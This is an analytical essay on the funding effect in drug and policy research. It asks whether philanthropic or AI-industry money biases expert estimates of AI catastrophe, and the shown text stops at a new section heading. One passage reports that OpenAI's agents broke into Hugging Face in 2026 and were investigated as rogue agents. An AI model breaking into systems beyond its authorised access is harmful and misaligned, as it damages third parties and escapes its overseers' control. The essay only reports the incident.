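# The funding effect in biomedical and policy research, and whether it extends to estimates of catastrophic risk

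## What the funding effect is and how it is measured

The funding effect is a statistical association between who paid for a study and whether its results or conclusions suit the payer. Researchers have measured it most often in drug trials, and also in work on tobacco, food and toxic chemicals. The sponsor in this literature is usually a company, but it can also be a government, a foundation or a private donor. Sponsors also pay for expert estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence or a pandemic will end in catastrophe. These estimates rest on far less data than a drug trial does, and whether the funding effect extends to them is an open question.

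The idea of a funding effect comes from drug research. Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy and planning at Tufts University, traced it to the mid-1980s in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012). Social scientists at that time compared company-funded drug studies with related studies funded by nonprofit organisations or government agencies, and found that outcomes correlated with the source of the money. Food Politics' *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (2025) still credits Krimsky with the term when discussing trials of red meat. In *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010), he had dated the start of this research to the early 1990s, but comparisons of drug trials by funder were in print by 1986, so his later account is the better one.

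Such a comparison requires knowing who funded each study. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities rights over inventions made with federal grants, and academic and commercial science became more closely linked. The *New England Journal of Medicine* began asking authors to disclose their interests in 1984, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed a year later. By Krimsky's count, the share of scientific and medical journals with a disclosure rule rose from 16% to about 85% in surveys taken between 1997 and 2009.

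The conflicts of interest that authors disclose are situations in which a second interest, such as income, could sway a professional judgment about something else, such as a patient's welfare. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, count professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones. Krimsky was less concerned about intellectual commitments, reasoning that they are usually evident from a scientist's writings, whereas financial interests have tended to stay hidden.

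A conflict of interest concerns one person's situation and may not affect their work, whereas a funding effect shows up only across many studies. In *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, Krimsky described the effect as holding "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale". A sponsor's name alone therefore doesn't show that a given study is wrong.

### Association and bias

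The literature is inconsistent about whether "funding effect" means only an association between a study's sponsorship and its findings, or also the cause of that association. Krimsky's 2010 article defined it as "an outcome in which commercial sponsorship of research influences its findings", which builds the cause into the definition. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* treats "funding effect" as another name for a bias. By 2012 Krimsky had taken a more careful position, arguing that the association is a symptom that several different causes could produce, and that social scientists should not make bias their default explanation. Using the term only for the association is more useful because it leaves room to ask what produced it.

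Some possible explanations for the funding effect involve no wrongdoing. Hicks (2013), in *The Funding Effect*, reports two from Krimsky. The first is that weak or dangerous compounds drop out during the long development process before a company pays for a clinical trial. Its trials would then produce favorable results more often than other people's even if every investigator were scrupulous. The second is that a company may test a near-copy of an existing drug on slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, and the drug really does work better in those patients.

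Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, rejects this caution. He argues that other funders have no consistent reason to skew results one way, so a steady gap between company trials and the rest can only mean that company money biases outcomes. This conclusion is premature because, although his argument addresses the possibility that the comparison group leans the other way, it ignores the possibility that the two groups tested different drugs.

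Head-to-head trials are a better test because they compare the sponsor's drug with another firm's approved product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) cites work on industry-funded comparisons of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, in which the results favoured whichever statin the sponsor made. Early screening of weak compounds cannot easily explain this pattern, because both drugs had passed it. Differences in dose or patients still could, but it would then matter who chose them.

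### Results and conclusions

According to Sismondo, investigators usually measure the effect by collecting the published trials in an area of treatment or for a class of drug, sorting them by declared source of funding, and comparing the outcomes. They often think of this as a medical study in which industry funding is the treatment and the soundness of the literature is the patient.

To measure the funding effect, researchers must decide what counts as a good outcome for the sponsor, which can be either a favourable result or a favourable conclusion. A result is favourable if the data support the sponsor's interests, while a conclusion is favourable if the authors interpret the data as supporting them.

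A study's conclusions can be much more favourable than its results. *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined 124 meta-analyses (studies that pool the numbers from earlier studies) of drugs for high blood pressure. It counted results as favourable only if they statistically favoured the drug under study, and conclusions as favourable if the meta-analysis's authors favoured the drug. Of the 49 meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had favourable results and 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions. Ties to one company did not predict favourable results but did predict favourable conclusions, even after Yank and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the meta-analyses. When the ties were to nonprofit groups, results and conclusions matched closely.

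The coding had weaknesses. The main coder knew which meta-analyses had company ties. A second coder, who did not know, checked a random sample of 24. The two agreed less about conclusions than about results, which is a concern because the finding is about conclusions. Epstein (2007), in *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, acknowledged the subjectivity but judged the key findings likely to be robust.

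For-profit funding seems to be linked to more favourable conclusions even when trial results are similar. In *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, Als-Nielsen and colleagues (2003) examined 370 trials and found that authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding and 51% of those with for-profit funding. The difference remained after adjusting for how well the drug had worked and for its side effects. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) found that, in drug and device studies generally, company funding is associated with more favourable efficacy results as well as more favourable conclusions.

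Coding rules also have to follow the sponsor's interest, so the same conclusion can sensibly be coded in opposite ways. Yank and colleagues counted a neutral or unclear conclusion as not favourable, because a company selling a blood-pressure drug needs readers to believe that it works. Mandrioli and colleagues, studying reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable. The maker of a sweetener suspected of causing weight gain can benefit from doubt, as cigarette companies did from reviews that left the harm of passive smoking unsettled. Researchers looking for a funding effect must first establish which answer the sponsor would like, and for a probability of catastrophe that is not always obvious.

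### Two ratios

Suppose that 60 of 100 sponsored studies are favourable, against 45 of 100 others. The numbers are invented. The risk ratio divides one proportion by the other:

0.60 / 0.45 = 1.33

Sponsored studies are a third more likely to be favourable. The odds ratio compares odds instead, meaning favourable studies divided by unfavourable ones:

(60/40) / (45/55) = 1.50 / 0.82 = 1.83

The studies are the same, but a hasty reader may take 1.83 to mean "83% more likely". The two measures nearly agree when favourable outcomes are rare but differ widely when they are common, as these further invented cases show.

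| Favourable, sponsored | Favourable, others | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 92 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

Favourable outcomes are common in published medical research, so this comes up constantly. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials with industry funding alone favoured the sponsor's treatment, as did 85 of 106 trials that combined industry money with other sources. The published odds ratio is 2.9. The same counts give a risk ratio of about 1.15. (Both groups had company money, so this is also a comparison between more and less of it, and says little about trials with none.)

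The funding effect can appear to shrink from one review to the next when the first reports an odds ratio and the second a risk ratio. *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies and found an odds ratio of 3.60 for conclusions that favoured industry. Cochrane later reported a risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions. These figures could describe effects of similar size. If 60% of the independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 3.60 would mean that 84% of the sponsored ones were, which is a risk ratio of 1.41.

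### Where a sponsor can matter

Hicks, drawing on the philosopher Kevin Elliott, lists six worrying routes from money to findings, none of which requires anyone to fabricate data. Catalog of Bias has a list of its own. With the choice of researcher added, they sort into four places:

- Who is funded: a sponsor can pay people who already hold a congenial view, so that the view becomes more visible although nobody changes their mind, which is selection by funders.
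- What is asked: a sponsor can favour questions whose likely answers suit it, as when research on a mental illness takes for granted that the remedy will be a drug.
- How the work is done: a sponsor can influence the choices that every study involves, such as the dose of a competitor's drug or the statistical threshold for calling a harm real.
- What is published and said: a sponsor can leave an unwelcome study in the drawer, or encourage a generous reading of a welcome one.

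Publication bias is the distortion of the published record that occurs because some results are more likely to be published than others. One source is studies that go unpublished because their results are unwelcome. Publication bias can account for much of the sponsorship effect. Drug Discovery News reports an analysis by Oostrom in which most of the effect disappeared once she included unpublished trials.

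All four can produce the same association between funding and results, but they call for different remedies. For example, a public register of trials helps when unfavorable results go unpublished, but it does nothing about a sponsor who hires only researchers who already agree with it.

### When the product is a probability

A subjective probability is a number for how likely a person thinks an event is, given without a long record of similar events. Suppose one adviser moves from 1% to 2% after taking a new sponsor's money, and another moves from 50% to 67%. The second shift is seventeen times the first in percentage points, but the odds roughly double in both cases, and in that sense the two advisers have changed their minds by the same amount. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. The first adviser's log-odds go from −4.60 to −3.89 and the second's from 0 to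 0.71, a rise of about 0.7 each. The difference between two log-odds is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the odds ratio, which tends to mislead in drug research, is a natural measure here, where many of the probabilities are small.

One can check a weather forecaster's accuracy by collecting all the days given a 30% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. Estimates of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, can't be checked this way because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. If the century passes safely, a reader who began evenly split between them should end at about 52 to 48 in favor of the first, because the first expert had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%. If a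 catastrophe does occur, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates. Records of smaller disasters can help check some of the inputs to an estimate, but the last step from those disasters to extinction is a matter of judgment.

This also removes a check used by Yank and colleagues, who compared the conclusions of meta-analyses with their results. A probability of extinction given on its own comes with almost no separate results to compare it with. A sponsor can therefore influence it more easily, but so can the forecaster's temperament, ideology or colleagues' views. The lack of a check is not, by itself, evidence that funding has influenced the estimate.

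Funding can enter at the same four places when the product is a probability rather than a trial. Funders decide which forecasters and institutes to support. Someone can also choose whether the question is about extinction or mass death, and whether it covers this decade or this century. There is no dose or comparator to pick, but someone may pick the past events to reason from and the experts whose answers are averaged. The experts may also drift towards the side that hired them, a shift known as the allegiance effect. A sponsor can then publicise one estimate and not another. It is uncertain how much any of this moves the estimates, and whether it moves them up or down.

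## The view that funders move estimates of catastrophe

People who suspect that money has influenced estimates of catastrophe disagree about the direction. Some think wealthy donors have raised the estimates by paying for a field whose jobs depend on the risk being large. Others blame the AI companies. Some of these critics say companies exaggerate the danger because fear makes the product sound powerful or brings in rules that shut out rivals, while others expect companies to hide danger, as tobacco firms did. Each argument depends on a claim about who pays or profits and a claim about how people react to that, and the evidence about money is generally much better than the evidence about psychology.

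### Donors who pay for concern

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he blamed "propaganda money", above all from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways other than philanthropy. His claim was also about public opinion, and most of the public's worries about AI, such as cheating and lost jobs, have little to do with extinction. Sacks has an interest in light regulation, though that doesn't make him wrong.

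Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. By late 2025 she put their combined giving at more than $1 billion and concluded that the movement was "top down". Her total covers efforts to study the risk and to reduce it, and her map includes university labs and blogs as well as campaign groups. Because the total mixes research money with advocacy money, it is a poor measure of either.

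Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, accepts much of the point about concentration. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and its largest funding partner, Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The article's figures allow a rough estimate of that share. It put climate philanthropy in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about twenty times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024. That would be between 22% and 37% of the total, though the real share could be higher because the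 $168 million may leave out grants for policy work.

An individual researcher can depend on this one donor far more than the average suggests. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, a mentoring programme that says 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. In November 2025 it also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that try to subvert their safeguards. Someone could take a first course, find a mentor and get a job, all through organisations that Coefficient Giving has funded. Grantees seem to see the problem too, as Coefficient Giving says many of its top ones want only a minority of their income to come from any single source.

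Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University's Fletcher School, suggests that donors might matter more in research on catastrophic risk than in other fields because few organised interests form around a danger that seems decades away and would affect everyone. He argues that anyone willing to spend therefore has an outsized influence, and that without other sources of money scholars will gravitate to the rich and "resist speaking truth to money". He was writing in 2024, just after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed. Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute £13.3 million in 2018.

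The best-known account of pressure comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of the methods of existential risk research at the end of 2021. The paper went through 28 versions and at least 20 reviewers. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether it would put off funders. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could cut off grants from sources linked to effective altruism, a movement many of these donors belong to. The scholars named Open Philanthropy as an example. According to Cremer and Kemp, some of them tried to stop the paper, largely for fear of offending funders.

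This is direct evidence that people in the field feared their funders, but it doesn't show that the funders would have punished anyone. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they didn't know if the fear was justified, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded to their account by offering to fund critical work. Cremer and Kemp also found that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, which suggests that loyalty played a part as well as money. The pressure they describe fell on a critique of methods, so we can only infer that it would also fall on a low estimate of risk. A post from January 2023, *speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, describes a similar reluctance. Its author had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and kept hearing that people there were holding back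 criticisms and concerns. The post is based on personal experience rather than a survey.

In steps, the argument is:

1. A few donors pay for a large part of the work on catastrophic risk. (Money)
2. Grants and jobs in the field would shrink if donors came to think the risk was small. (Money)
3. People whose income depends on a belief tend to adopt it, or to keep quiet about their doubts. (Psychology)
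4. No record of past catastrophes pulls a mistaken estimate back. (Neither: this premise is about evidence)
5. So published estimates are higher than they would be under other funders.

The argument depends mostly on its psychological premise, and the evidence for that premise in this field is anecdotal. A weaker argument does not need the premise, because funders can raise the published estimates just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten people study a risk, and five of them put it at 1% and five at 10%. Their average is 5.5%. If a donor funds all five of the worried researchers and one of the others, and only those six publish, the published average is 8.5%. All six estimates may be honest, but a reader who takes them for the opinion of the whole field will be misled.

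These donors may also not need a high estimate. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original case for working on AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A foundation that will fund work on a 1% chance of extinction doesn't need its grantees to report 10%. Still, it has to choose between causes, and a 10% chance is a stronger reason to fund one than a 1% chance.

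Berger explains the organisation's role by saying that governments move too slowly to build safeguards and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient Giving sorts its grants under three aims: helping people see what AI systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people to work on both. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI also had "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth, and that the organisation wanted to see those benefits realised. Much of the work it lists would be useful at almost any estimate of the risk. Cybench, for example, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which even a person who thinks extinction is absurd might want to know.

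### Companies that gain from alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by racing towards superintelligence. Within a week Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown. Several critics concluded that these men describe their product as a threat to humanity because the description helps to sell it.

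Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that the most valuable companies in history must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He adds that buyers will assume such a technology can also handle everyday tasks like answering email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, doesn't accuse him of lying, but thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

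Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, alleges a different motive, accusing AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. For example, a safety licence costing $10 million (an invented figure) would take a thousandth of the revenue of a company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, is more worried about democracy than about start-ups. He thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how it is governed.

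Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that executives' warnings about the end of the world benefit their companies by drawing attention away from complaints about data centres and AI in classrooms. The executives issued the warnings just as opposition to both was growing across party lines. She adds that the people who profit from AI are also likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

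Combined, these critics' premises are:

1. AI companies gain when investors and customers think their products are extraordinarily powerful, and the largest companies gain when regulation burdens small rivals more than themselves. (Money)
2. Audiences hear a warning of danger as a sign of power, and worried legislators turn for advice to whoever seems to understand the danger. (Psychology)
3. People inside a company come to say, and perhaps to believe, what helps the company. (Psychology)
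4. So the companies' public estimates of danger are higher than the evidence warrants.

Serazio doesn't need the premise about people inside the company, because he argues that the warning sells the product whatever the speaker believes. But without that premise he can't reach the conclusion, because a true warning would also be good advertising, so the fact that a warning sells the product is no reason to think it is exaggerated.

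The premise that AI companies have a lot of money at stake is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It is harder to establish that alarm helps those sales. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, which is the opposite of what the hype argument predicts, at least in the short run. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies seem to prefer such themes to catastrophe in their own advertising. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) rejects the hype, distraction and regulation explanations.

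Defenders of the regulation argument also have to explain why a good deal of AI money goes to fighting regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says this kind of spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A defender could answer that the companies object to rules that other people write and would welcome their own. That is roughly Stoller's complaint, and it may be right, but who writes the rules has no particular bearing on whether a 10% estimate is too high.

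AI companies and their critics in the safety movement also know each other well, which makes the influence of funding harder to identify. Josh Marshall observed in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) are common both among AI developers and among those warning of the danger. If an executive gives the same high estimate as old friends at a nonprofit, the company's interest is only one possible explanation.

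### Companies that gain from reassurance

The tobacco comparison suggests the opposite. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that evidence of harm can lead to regulation that reduces an industry's profits. Tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products for decades, and Exxon chose not to disclose accurate forecasts of global warming that its own scientists made in the late 1970s. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect technology companies to behave the same way and argue that this is already happening.

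Most of their examples come from social media. Besides publication bias and selection by funders, they describe restricting the data that outsiders need, a method that suits technology companies especially well. Several large platforms have ended the access that researchers relied on in the 2010s or raised its price, and X demanded that some researchers delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

The most instructive example concerns the threshold for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of data at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 5%. In a study of whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a laxer threshold of 10%. A later collaboration between Meta and academics tested whether leaving the platform affected the 2020 election, and estimated that it reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%.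 The p-value was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, and the team reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice. The complaint is that the two studies applied different standards, since 7.6% would have counted as significant under the threshold Meta had used for a benefit.

As an argument about estimates of danger:

1. Evidence of harm leads to rules that cost companies money. (Money)
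2. Companies hold much of the evidence and pay many of the people who study it. (Money)
3. Researchers and officials treat the evidence that reaches them as a fair sample. (Psychology)
4. So their estimates of danger are lower than the full evidence would support.

This argument relies on weaker psychological assumptions than the others. It requires only that people fail to allow for studies they have never seen, not that anyone deceives themselves for the sake of a salary. Its weak point is the extrapolation from teenagers on Instagram to human extinction, since AI companies have no hidden data on past extinctions. They do have the results of their own safety tests and the records of their own accidents, and outsiders need both to judge how likely something worse is.

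This information seems to have become harder to get. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the change to about 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their products and restricted what staff could publish. Companies can instead invite outside researchers in. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* recounts that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote an observer of Meta's election research who called a similar arrangement "independence by permission". Needing OpenAI's permission did not prevent the investigators from publishing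 an account of a serious failure.

AI companies could both exaggerate danger and hide it. A chief executive might talk freely about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet and say very little about what the current model did in a test last month. But anyone who holds both views can explain whatever a company says, alarming or soothing, as self-interest. To test the theory, they would have to specify beforehand which message suits which audience, then check what companies told each one.

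### The sums

Figures for the industry's political money come from several sources and overlap. Campaign Legal Center counted what OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, added up what two networks of super PACs then spent in the primaries. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers lobbying by eleven technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of the year. Half-year lobbying figures for individual companies come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, gives Meta's figure for the third quarter.

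| Who paid | For what | When | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | 2026, expected | over $1bn | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity | 2026, part-year | over $150m | Coefficient Giving |
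| AI companies, executives, investors | Super PACs and dark money groups | Before the 2026 midterms | over $180m | Campaign Legal Center |
| Two AI super PAC networks | Primaries | 2026 | $50.7m | Sledge |
| Eleven technology companies and trade groups | Federal lobbying, all issues | January–March 2026 | $20m | Issue One |
| Google | Federal lobbying, all issues | January–June 2026 | about $6.5m | Digi.no |
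| Microsoft | Federal lobbying, all issues | January–June 2026 | about $5m | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | January–June 2026 | $3.53m | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | January–June 2026 | $2.22m | Digi.no |
| Meta | Federal lobbying, all issues | July–September 2026 | $5.9m | Gold |

Both kinds of spending are rising. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and says it did so because transformative AI may arrive soon. Its biosecurity grants were only $30 million in 2024, so arguments about donors' influence on estimates of AI catastrophe increasingly apply to pandemics too. On the industry side, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on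 Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further spike in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible regulation.

The money behind concern exceeds the industry's political spending. If every quarter matched the first, the eleven companies and their trade groups would spend about $80 million a year on lobbying. Adding the $180 million of political gifts makes $260 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving's money goes largely to research and training, which is where estimates of catastrophe come from. Lobbying and campaign advertisements produce no estimates, so the industry's political spending is better evidence of what companies want than of any influence on forecasters. The table also omits the companies' own research budgets, which, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, are far larger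 than those of the best-funded academic labs. The argument that companies bury evidence depends mostly on those budgets.

Political money also comes from both sides. Public First, a network that supports tighter regulation, set out to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores. The spending did not reliably win elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost.

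The New York Post publicised a much larger total from a report by the Bull Moose Project, which put spending by a network of "doomer" donors at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's treatment deceptive. Coefficient Giving, which the report places at the centre of the network, has given away about $7 billion in its history, including large programmes in global health and farm animal welfare. The $5.9 billion therefore very probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI.

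Donors and AI companies may soon be harder to tell apart. In 2025 Coefficient Giving still got most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, though it also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, Berger expects American philanthropy to gain about $40 billion a year, much of it from people who own shares in the two companies. The Next Web concludes that the budget for scrutinising AI would then rise and fall with the price of AI stocks. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, is already a small example of this arrangement. It made about $30 million in grants in 2025 and was an early investor in Anthropic, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. If it still holds those shares, it gains when Anthropic's value rises, but critics of the AI companies disagree about whether a high estimate of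 catastrophe would raise or lower that value.

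## The view that money follows belief

Many of the people who warn of AI catastrophe did so before anyone paid them to. On this view, donors and founders put money into the field because they were already worried, so suspicion of funders has cause and effect backwards. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander called the stories about companies exaggerating danger for profit "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would serve the companies badly. He was writing about companies, and his reasons apply only partly to donors.

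### Experts outside the companies

Alexander replies that people without company interests are no calmer about AI, though they should be if those interests produced the alarm. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, along with several well-known individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, is not worried.

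Three people are too small a sample to settle much, and Hinton is a poor example of an unaffiliated expert because he worked at Google until he quit to speak out. He belongs with the employees who left their companies in alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, later spoke of a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level.

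Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million is good evidence that he means what he says. The departures are much weaker evidence of how common his view is, because employees who think the danger is overblown have no reason to resign over it, and the press doesn't report on unworried people changing jobs. The survey is more useful here because its organisers chose people who had presented papers at AI conferences, whether or not they were worried. Most of those people presumably never had a grant from an AI safety donor.

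### Warnings from before the money

Alexander's claim about company leaders is the easiest to check, because some of them left dated records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published an account of a strategy meeting on 27 October 2013 (MIRI 2014). One participant was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Amodei did not have his own company until 2021.

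Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and a third guest often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy, according to the transcript MIRI released. This doesn't show how likely Amodei thought the danger was, but a biophysicist with no stake in AI would hardly have bothered to argue about strategy if he had thought the danger imaginary.

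By July 2017 Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI, and a blogger looking into the risk of superintelligence sought him out because he both built AI systems and worried about them. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) he argued that the most valuable safety research would also help with present-day problems. On a podcast that month he worried about an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert such a race. Amodei returned to recognisably the same idea in 2026, when he called for companies to coordinate a slowdown.

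The 2017 statements came before he ran a company, but Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million that year, as Politico (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Only the 2013 record predates both his job in AI and that grant.

Sam Altman's record is less consistent. In February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. A sceptic could answer that he may already have had a company in mind. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and a blog post he published in September 2024 about the future of AI did not mention extinction. By September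 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. The 2015 post supports Alexander's claim about what the leaders said before they had companies, but an early conviction doesn't explain why Altman's warnings have come and gone since then.

The worry about AI risk is older than any of these companies. Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for most of her career, recalls that about twenty people around the South Bay in California shared it in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded (*AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*). David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", although he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). A reader of Grace's post pointed out that although nobody invented AI risk to sell AI, somebody could still be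 using it for that.

At least one large donor, Jaan Tallinn, also came to the subject through the people he later supported. In a May 2011 conversation with Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, Tallinn said that he knew little of its research output and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem in the first place (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

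None of this makes the belief correct. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) grants that the insiders are sincere but denies that this is a reason to believe them. He points out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, so a shared subculture could have produced their agreement without any influence from funders. This is a fair objection to trusting the estimates, but it is separate from the objection about money.

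### Whether the plot would pay

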